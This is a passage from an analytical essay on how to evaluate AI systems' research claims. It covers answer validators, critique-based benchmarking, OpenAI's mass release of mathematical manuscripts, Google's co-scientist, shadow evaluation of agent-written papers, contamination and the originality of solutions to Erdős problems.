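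This review seems to have stalled. In June 2026 Stanford still listed only ten solved questions, as in the original paper. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers accepted (17.6%), but people had confirmed none of them. The leaderboard didn't show how many of the 88 anyone had checked, so reviewers may have rejected them or never looked at them. It listed nine models, none from 2026.

### Can a validator's accuracy carry over to open questions?

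The validator appears to have been stricter on UQ than on the exam questions. The exam results imply that it accepted about 11% of wrong answers. At that rate, it would accept about 57 out of 500 answers from a model that got everything wrong. On UQ it accepted 25 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which had also answered the exam questions. Yet a smaller share of the answers it accepted on UQ turned out to be right.

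The most likely explanation is that right answers were much rarer on UQ. Many UQ questions also call for a long proof, where a single bad step can be hard to spot, while an exam question usually has a short, definite answer. A validator may also recognise some answers to Humanity's Last Exam from its training data, which it can't do for questions nobody has answered.

Open questions may also lead to more convincing mistakes. If a question has stayed open because the obvious approach fails subtly, a model may take that approach and a validator model with similar training may accept it. An exam's answer key would reveal this shared mistake, but an open question has no answer key, so the two models' agreement looks like confirmation.

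Nie and colleagues tested whether the validators' accuracy on the exam carried over to Stack Exchange questions. They used 30 that had accepted answers but were otherwise selected in the same way as the rest of UQ. The results were similar to those on the exam. But the sample is small, and somebody had managed to answer these questions, which is the one difference that matters here.

The researchers also compared the validator with people on 25 real UQ questions. The two agreed on 92% of Gemini's answers, but nearly all of that agreement came from answers that both rejected. The validator accepted three answers, while people accepted only one.

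### Treating an answer as right until someone shows an error

Reviewers may be able to confirm one specific mistake in a 50-page proof within minutes, even if most of them couldn't check the whole proof. Suppose a model claims to have proved a much harder version of Vera's lemma, and a critic produces a network of eight points that contradicts one of the intermediate steps. The reviewer only has to check that network against that step.

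*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a specific claim of error that survives review. The test doesn't need an answer key, and models write the questions as well as the answers.

In each round, one model writes a question and its own answer. A second model can challenge that answer or argue that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, and if the challenge succeeds, the question is discarded. Otherwise, the second model answers the question. The first model then accepts the answer, points to an error, or objects that the answer skips too many steps to be checked.

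The two models can then debate the objection for up to five turns each, and then the other models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide, looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence for it and the debate. If they can't settle it, the round doesn't count.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 answers from the other models. GPT-3.5 had up to five tries at each question but produced a valid one in only 8 areas. The human reviewers, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours in total and could use any tools, including language models.

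The researchers estimate a strength *s* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each question from the results. The chance that an answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *s*)).

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one two units stronger has an 88% chance. This makes it possible to compare models without asking anyone to judge how hard a question is.

The resulting scores predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for a prediction based only on how often answers survive overall. The rankings also correlated with those from three mathematics competitions at 0.82 to 0.85 (a correlation of 1 would mean the same order).

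Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because four of the eight models were much stronger than the others. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of about 0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank the best models, the task evaluators most need help with.

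Marro and colleagues also replaced the human reviewers with each of the models in turn. Even GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 93% of verdicts, and the rankings hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign that people could judge disputes between models much more capable than themselves. The result is encouraging, but the errors were ones that current models make and can explain. A far stronger model might make mistakes that take a lot of expertise to understand even after someone has pointed them out.

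### What the critics have to be able to do

The method assumes that a wrong answer contains an error that someone can show in a short excerpt. This is often true in mathematics and programming but less often in historical interpretation. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where people disagree about what counts as correct.

It also assumes that a critic will find the error. In this experiment, only the model that wrote a question critiqued the answers to it. If GPT-3.5 wrote a question and failed to notice a mistake in GPT-5.2's answer, the answer counted as correct. The scoring partly corrects for this by treating the question as an easy one, so the ranking may be fair even though some of the "correct" answers are wrong. To find out whether a particular answer was true, an evaluator would need more and stronger critics.

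First Proof's second batch shows how much grading depends on the critic. GPT-5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 5 misused a theorem. A reviewer could probably have confirmed this quickly, but only after an expert critic had spotted it. ProofCouncil's unsupported claim on Problem 8 was probably true, so a critic could only have objected to the missing proof.

A question only enters the test if its author can give an answer that survives criticism. This keeps out impossible questions, but also most of the problems that no current model can solve. The experiment therefore tested new questions of moderate difficulty, not open problems that mathematicians have worked on for years. Critics could attack a proposed solution to an open problem in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

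### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI's October release was a much larger practical test of this kind of checking. The company had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, as The Free Press Journal reports, and grouped the 722 resulting manuscripts into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

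Experts work much more slowly. They spent about a day and a half on each submission in First Proof's second batch. At that rate, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take nearly 1,100 working days, and some manuscripts are probably much longer than First Proof allowed.

Thousands of research mathematicians could together get through that work, but only a few people can judge any given paper, and they have their own research to do. Unlike First Proof's submissions, most of these manuscripts have no assigned referees.

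Many experts will also give up on a paper they can't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

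The mathematician in Information Age also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". That might be a correct warning, or the model might have rejected a right answer. A reader can't tell how much to trust the verdict without knowing how often the model is wrong about proofs like this one.

### What has anyone checked?

On 29 November Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, the same share as at the release. That leaves about 216 main results that depend on human review. Either OpenAI had added few of the further Lean proofs it promised, or the figure was out of date.

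Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. A reviewer can confirm a local mistake like this without reading all three papers in full. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

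These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release. That isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody seems to have published how many manuscripts experts have read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Reports about the official review also conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by a group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since the group mainly advised on how to publish the results and could hardly have checked hundreds of new proofs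 within weeks of forming in September.

Even a claimed proof of a famous problem can go unchecked for weeks. One of the manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article from late November, reports that the proof was still unchecked more than seven weeks after its release. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The same summary reports that researchers verified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the week after he announced it. That proof was written in Lean, and its fame no doubt helped too.

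Someone still has to read a paper even when it comes with a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has not checked the one in the paper.

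Under Marro and colleagues' rule, a manuscript would count as correct if it survived critics' attempts to find an error. That rule is reasonable only if capable critics have tried. For most of the 719 manuscripts that remain, outsiders can't tell whether experts have looked for errors and found none or haven't looked. OpenAI could make this clearer by recording who has read each proof and how much of it they checked.

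On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Critics can't begin checking the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

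## What changes when the answer comes from an experiment?

A mathematician can check a complete proof by reading it, even if that takes months. Testing most claims in biology or machine learning requires an experiment, and one experiment usually makes a hypothesis more or less likely without settling it, because the measurement may be noisy or a different mechanism may have produced the same result.

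An evaluator therefore can't grade a new hypothesis with a verifier or Lean, and the evidence may be slow to arrive. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, warn that an AI-generated hypothesis "can take decades to validate". A laboratory that has kept a finding secret can supply the answer immediately, as mathematicians did for First Proof. But laboratories tend to publish their research in stages, so their earlier papers may already contain hints of the result.

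### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In early 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist on an unpublished finding from Imperial College London. The co-scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, debate them and refine the best ones. The Imperial biologists chose a question they had been thinking about for over ten years and had recently investigated in the laboratory, according to the college's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

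The question was how genetic elements called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. These are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel to other cells using parts of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage typically has a *capsid*, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. A given tail fits only some bacteria, yet biologists had found cf-PICIs in many species.

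*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system received a one-page brief and two papers, and could also consult the open literature. It produced five proposals in two days. Its top-ranked proposal was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. The laboratory's experiments had already confirmed this. According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, José Penadés, who co-led the experiments, was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his research, and the company said it did not.

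So the exact finding was probably secret, but much of the reasoning behind it was already public. In January 2023, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, including Penadés, had published a paper whose title says that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails". It seems to have been one of the two papers the system received. A commentary in the same issue, Schmidt, Faith and Secor's *PICI thieves* (2023), also explained that some of these elements make their own capsids and steal tails from "helper" phages, which they exploit to spread.

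| Point | Status when Google ran the test |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own capsids and pack their own DNA into them | Published in January 2023 |
| The only phage parts they need are tails | Published in January 2023 |
| They occur in both of the main groups of bacteria (gram-positive and gram-negative) | Published in January 2023 |
| They can use tails from diverse phages, which lets them reach other species | Confirmed in the laboratory but unpublished |

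The system had to infer the last row from the first three. That is a real step, because taking a tail from one helper phage doesn't mean an element can use tails from many others. But the question made the tail an obvious place to look, since the element supplies everything else and the system was asked how it gets into new species. The biologists seem to have taken a similar route. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) reports that they had found the elements in multiple host species and then hypothesized that the capsids might join the tails of non-helper phages.

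Accounts of what the system received also differ. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the 2026 Nature version of Google's report, mentions "only minimal background information". If one of the two papers supplied with the brief contained most of the premises, that phrase understates what the system was given. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) instead lists the question, an introduction and a set of references. It also quotes an outside expert, Maria Liakata, who urged caution.

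One correct hypothesis is some evidence that a system is better than random guessing, but an evaluator would want to see the same result on ten or twenty questions before relying on it. Suppose a well-read microbiologist could name five plausible mechanisms. A system that ranked these five at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, so a single success can multiply the odds that the system is better than random by at most five.

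Headlines that contrasted ten years with two days compared different kinds of work. The biologists spent part of their time on experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. They had also discovered the elements and published the papers it started from. It would be fairer to give the same brief and papers to microbiologists outside the group and count how many suggested the tails within two days.

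The test also couldn't give credit for a correct hypothesis that the laboratory hadn't investigated. In mathematics, referees can accept a proof that looks nothing like the author's, but here only the top proposal matched an experiment that someone had already done. *AI mirrors experimental science* reports that some of the five proposals opened new lines of research in the laboratories. One of the others may also turn out to be true, but it can't be counted as right or wrong until it has been tested.

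### Asking authors to grade a rival paper

A good hypothesis is only the start of an empirical project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the rest of the work with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. These reviewers judged its quality rather than whether it agreed with their own findings, so an agent could in principle do well with a different approach.

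Machine learning suits this kind of test because an agent can run the experiments on computers, without a laboratory. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for analysing tables has come to differ in character from the data it learned from.

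The agent for each paper was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had a computer, web access, paid time on graphics processors and $3,000 for calls to the model. The researchers set a deadline of five days and later extended it by one day. They also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research. The table gives the authors' scores.

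| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault by themselves. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors started with. They went wrong by abandoning those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

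Google's test of the co-scientist stopped at the hypothesis, and these agents also came close to the experts at that stage. If Kirgis and colleagues had graded only the initial hypotheses, the agents might have looked like capable researchers.

The agents also had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. A copy of the model reviewed each draft without seeing the work behind it, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging AI research may be easier for models than producing it, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this from two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The validators for UQ posed the same difficulty.

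### How far can two papers go?

An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median was 30%. At that rate, two papers would both be rejected about half the time. The scores are more informative than the count of failures, since neither paper came near the threshold. A repeat of the personas experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex harness gave similar results, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures.

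The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. They might have been harsh on an approach they had rejected or on a rival to their own work. Some of them also co-wrote the evaluation. Blind reviewers would have had fewer of these biases, but they would have known less about the question and given less reliable verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

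I doubt that bias changed the outcome. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review, and the models' own reviews listed similar faults. Bias would matter much more for a paper close to the acceptance threshold, where the verdict could depend on how much the reviewer liked the method. Adding one or two experts who hadn't worked on the question would help, and the researchers have invited others to judge the material they released.

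Grading is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because each in-depth review takes days. The work per paper may be similar to First Proof's, but a shadow evaluation can draw on far fewer suitable reviewers, because only a paper's authors have worked on exactly the same question without publishing the answer. The personas paper is already public, so an agent with web access could now look it up.

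### An enzyme that someone else had found

Kirgis and colleagues could be fairly sure that the original papers weren't online. But in September 2026, a dispute in biology raised the possibility that a researcher had given an AI company the answer himself.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system they later turned into a tool for editing genes, as an unusual repeating sequence in DNA. Claude found a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

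Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries a CNN report, describes the search. Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases from a very large DNA database. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic says it then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One of the agents found the repeats.

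Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times report, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

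Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so his account is consistent with the first of these claims. The finding could be new to the scientific literature even if some people already knew of it.

### How can a user's input carry the answer?

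The most direct way for a model to pick up a user's idea is within a single conversation. A biologist might upload a draft on Monday and ask on Tuesday which enzymes deserve more attention. If the model still has the draft, it may restate the biologist's own idea. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations could do this months later, when the biologist has forgotten what was in the draft.

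The answer could spread beyond the user's account if a company trained a new model on the conversations, which might then give the idea to anyone who asked a suitable question. Employees could also read the conversation and put what they learned into a prompt. Even if the user never shared a draft, a long series of questions about one obscure enzyme would reveal that an expert considered it important. First Proof's organisers tried to block these routes with zero data retention, but a biologist who uses a chatbot for everyday work may never have thought of that work as a future test problem.

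In this case, the prompt that Anthropic describes seems too general to have given away the answer. The main suspicion is then that Claude learned it in training, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial. But the answers could match without a leak. According to The Insider, Mestre's group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself, and two competent searches of the same data can easily produce the same result.

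How surprising the match is depends on how much the enzyme stood out. If Anthropic had picked 20 of the 3,500 candidates at random, each would have had a 0.6% chance of being chosen. But the agents weren't choosing at random, and a repeating pattern beside an unusual gene is just what someone who knew the history of CRISPR would look for. So independent rediscovery seems quite plausible to me, though specialists in biology can judge this better.

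Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded the relevant drafts. If the older model found the same system, Claude evidently didn't need his drafts. If it failed, the reason could be the missing information or the older model's weaker abilities. Outside experts could also check the agents' logs for details that appear in his manuscript but that nobody could have derived from the data.

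If Mestre's account is accurate, his work also partly supports Claude's finding, because another group reached the same result, though both relied on some of the same data. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Finding out what the enzyme system does will require further experiments.

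### Predicting a result before anyone has it

An evaluator who asks about unfinished experiments does not have to keep the answers secret because, as with open problems, no answers exist yet. Early data from an experiment could still leak, however. The evaluator first fixes a precise question, such as whether a drug will reduce the growth of a certain bacterium by at least half. The model then gives a probability, which the evaluator records with a date and scores when the result arrives.

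A common way to score such predictions is the *Brier score*. If the model gives a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Kirgis and colleagues' survey is a small example of this method, with people rather than models making the predictions. The twelve collaborators answered before they saw any results. They gave a median 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. The authors rejected both papers, so that estimate scores 0.09. The collaborators also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would produce some minor findings of interest to the authors, which they did, so that estimate scores 0.16.

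They predicted the engineering less accurately. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents resolved all but one of the technical problems they met. But ten of twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. For that question, the evaluators had to judge what counts as a shortcut after seeing the results. A question about a measured quantity leaves less room for such judgement.

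A few predictions can't show whether a forecaster is any good. If a model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, it takes about 92 independent questions to reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish the model's performance from guessing. Running 92 biology experiments just for a test would be very expensive, so an evaluator would have to use experiments that laboratories were already doing.

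### The cost of waiting, and of not waiting

The outcomes may also arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI's strongest entry in First Proof was GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October. If an experiment takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the tested model by the time it is scored. An evaluator can choose experiments that finish within weeks, but then the test leaves out slow work such as long clinical trials, and a model that succeeds on quick experiments may not succeed on slow ones.

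Even when the result arrives, it may be wrong. Suppose that a model predicts the truth with probability *a* and an experiment reports the truth with probability *e*. If their errors are independent, the model's prediction agrees with the experiment with probability

*S* = *a*·*e* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

If the experiments are right 90% of the time, a model that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time, and a perfect model will score 90%. Repeating each experiment would raise the perfect model's score but would cost more and take longer.

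A retrospective test avoids the wait by using completed experiments. The evaluator describes the method, hides the result and asks the model to predict it. This makes contamination possible again, even with papers published after the training cutoff, because conference abstracts or press releases may have reported the results earlier. Models trained only on text from before a historical date could avoid some of this, but the existing ones are too weak for most modern science.

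The description of the experiment can also reveal the result. Researchers usually write it after they know what happened, and they tend to give the most space to the measurement that turned out to matter. Published experiments are more likely to have worked than unpublished ones. If 80% of the experiments in a test supported their hypothesis, a model could score 80% by always predicting success. The evaluator can counter this by balancing the outcomes or by asking which of two results is real, though a model may recognise the false one from how it is written.

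A cheaper compromise is to test mostly on finished experiments and add a smaller set of predictions about unfinished ones. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right about finished experiments but only 55 of 100 similar questions about unfinished ones, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Leaked results or hints in the descriptions probably account for some of the higher score, so the evaluator should give more weight to the 55.

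## Does solving an open problem show that a model had a new idea?

A solution to an open problem is new, but it doesn't necessarily contain an original idea. Some problems stay open because nobody has spent much time on them, and standard methods may be enough to solve them.

In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem with no known earlier solution that an AI system solved by itself. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and says that it was solved with known methods.

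A model can also work out an idea for itself that someone else has already had. That would be good evidence of its ability, even if mathematicians gained little from the idea.

### What do the announcements leave out?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the text of his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) writes the claim about AI's ability as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some rate of success. Each "some" needs to be replaced with specifics. Tao argues that most of the public evidence can't provide them because it doesn't come from controlled conditions. He names four problems: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination.

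A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried its model on 20 problems, a success rate of 50%, or on 2,000, a success rate of 0.5%. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Tao as saying that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Some groups do report results for every problem they tried. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Gemini solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

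The amount of computation used matters for a similar reason, since a proof looks the same whether it took one short attempt or a thousand long ones.

Human guidance can be substantial even when a model writes most of the mathematics. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about whether a well-known optimization method always converges. The model kept producing faulty proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu put the correct parts into the next prompt, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had proved a simplified version. He explained this process, so readers can see what he contributed.

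Outsiders often can't tell whether a model solved a problem without human help. In First Proof's first round, Google and OpenAI together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, while people using public models solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists undisclosed human input as one possible reason for the gap, along with better unreleased models and better harnesses. Google said nobody had intervened in its run.

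Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely compare models on the same problems. A controlled benchmark can deal with everything on this list except contamination, which they try to reduce by choosing open problems.

Human guidance or contamination can supply a proof's main idea, so both matter when judging whether the model's proof is original. Unreported failures and costs make the model's success rate hard to estimate, but they don't make any particular proof less original.

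### Discoveries that were already in print

The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems began as a literature search. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) recounts that Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems.

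In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke correctly describe these as published solutions they had located. Weil made the mistake in his announcement, and Bloom corrected it.

Barreto and Price made a similar mistake that December. Barreto posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős problem 333 and described the problem as probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved autonomously. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto said it was the second time he had made this mistake. After the pair solved problem 728, a forum member with a good record of finding old solutions searched for one and found none, though no search can prove that none exists.

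A Lean proof doesn't show that an idea is new. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), a paper from the start-up Axiom Math, concerns whole numbers that aren't divisible by any square above 1. Such a number is a "dead end" if appending any digit makes it divisible by such a square. The paper proves that about one whole number in 760 million is a dead end. It reports that the company's system produced the argument automatically, with a complete Lean proof. After the paper appeared, the mathematician K. Soundararajan told the company that Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947, as Axiom Math acknowledges on the page with its Lean files.

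Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported in February 2026 that one of Axiom Math's recent proofs was "a misrepresented literature search result". The article doesn't name the proof, but it is probably this one. If so, the description may be too harsh, since the system could have found the argument without Mirsky's paper.

An earlier solution can also be somewhere specialists don't think to look. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 test used to select China's olympiad team. For First Proof's first round, Martin Hairer contributed a problem without realising that a partial proof had once been on his website. An internet archive had kept a copy, which was found soon after the round began.

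These cases may be typical of problems that few people follow. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a large AI search through open problems in functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions. It lists 126 full solutions, 140 problems that the literature had already answered, and 116 whose answers followed from published results. About two-thirds of these 382 answers were already published or implied by published work. The true share could be higher, because the literature searches weren't exhaustive.

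### Contamination as a matter of degree

Contamination is easy to define when a published solution is in the training data. It is harder to define when the data contains most of a solution, or a method that needs only a small change. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

The proof of Erdős problem 1196 seems to be among the more original ones. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number *n* in such a set is at least *x*, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, obtained a proof from ChatGPT. Scientific American's *An amateur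 just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes the proof's method as one no human had thought of, which in practice means that the experts knew of no earlier use.

The table arranges some of the cases by how much of the solution already existed.

| What was already in print | Example |
|---|---|
| A solution to the same problem | Erdős problems 333 and 339 |
| The same result, where few people would look | Erdős problem 397; Axiom Math's dead ends |
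| A result that implies the answer | 116 of the problems in functional analysis |
| A proof of a closely related theorem | First Proof's problem on Möbius bands |
| The tools, but not this use of them | First Proof's problem on a randomly moving curve |
| No similar method that experts knew of | Erdős problem 1196 |

An evaluator still needs a rule for how much overlap is too much. *EULER* (2026), which tests a system for mathematical discovery, asked two curators whether the overlapping material would materially shorten the route to an answer. A shared title or a similar statement only triggered a closer look. Of 146 such alerts, 23 involved a real clue, such as the idea for a proof. The curators replaced 18 of the tasks and blocked the clue in the other five. They made these decisions before seeing how any system had done, so they couldn't dismiss a success afterwards by finding a resemblance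 to earlier work.

Even when earlier work closely matches a model's proof, it can be unclear whether the model came up with the idea itself. Scientific American describes a proof that two researchers, Song and Hua, obtained from ChatGPT. They later found earlier publications with very similar ideas, but they cannot tell whether the model drew on them.

### Why Bloom treats the unit distance conjecture differently

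Bloom objected to using his full list of Erdős problems as a benchmark partly because the effort people had put into them varied so much. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until his website revived them. A problem may therefore have been open for 50 years even though nobody worked on it for nearly all of that time. Carlo Pagano, who worked with Google DeepMind on several Erdős problems, also told Howlett that he wanted a test with problems of broader interest.

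Bloom makes an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which AI has solved. All three were famous in their fields and had already led to many papers and partial results. When specialists have already tried the obvious approaches, a solution is more likely to contain something they lacked.

Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. Placing *n* points along a line, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs at that distance, and a well-chosen square grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* was large enough.

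Most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* reports that Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result, showing that ε can be larger than 0.014.

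OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on it and gave a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had written the proof, he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. This is a sensible way to judge the work because it holds a model to the same standard as a person.

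Other mathematicians' use of the method is stronger evidence of a useful idea. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture. The conjecture predicts that for any set of numbers, there must be either very many sums of its members or very many products. They found sets of real numbers where the number of sums and the number of products both grow more slowly than expected, though the conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

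The announcement still has some of the gaps Tao describes. It can show that a model once produced an important argument, but not how often the model fails on comparable problems.

### A first reading of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions

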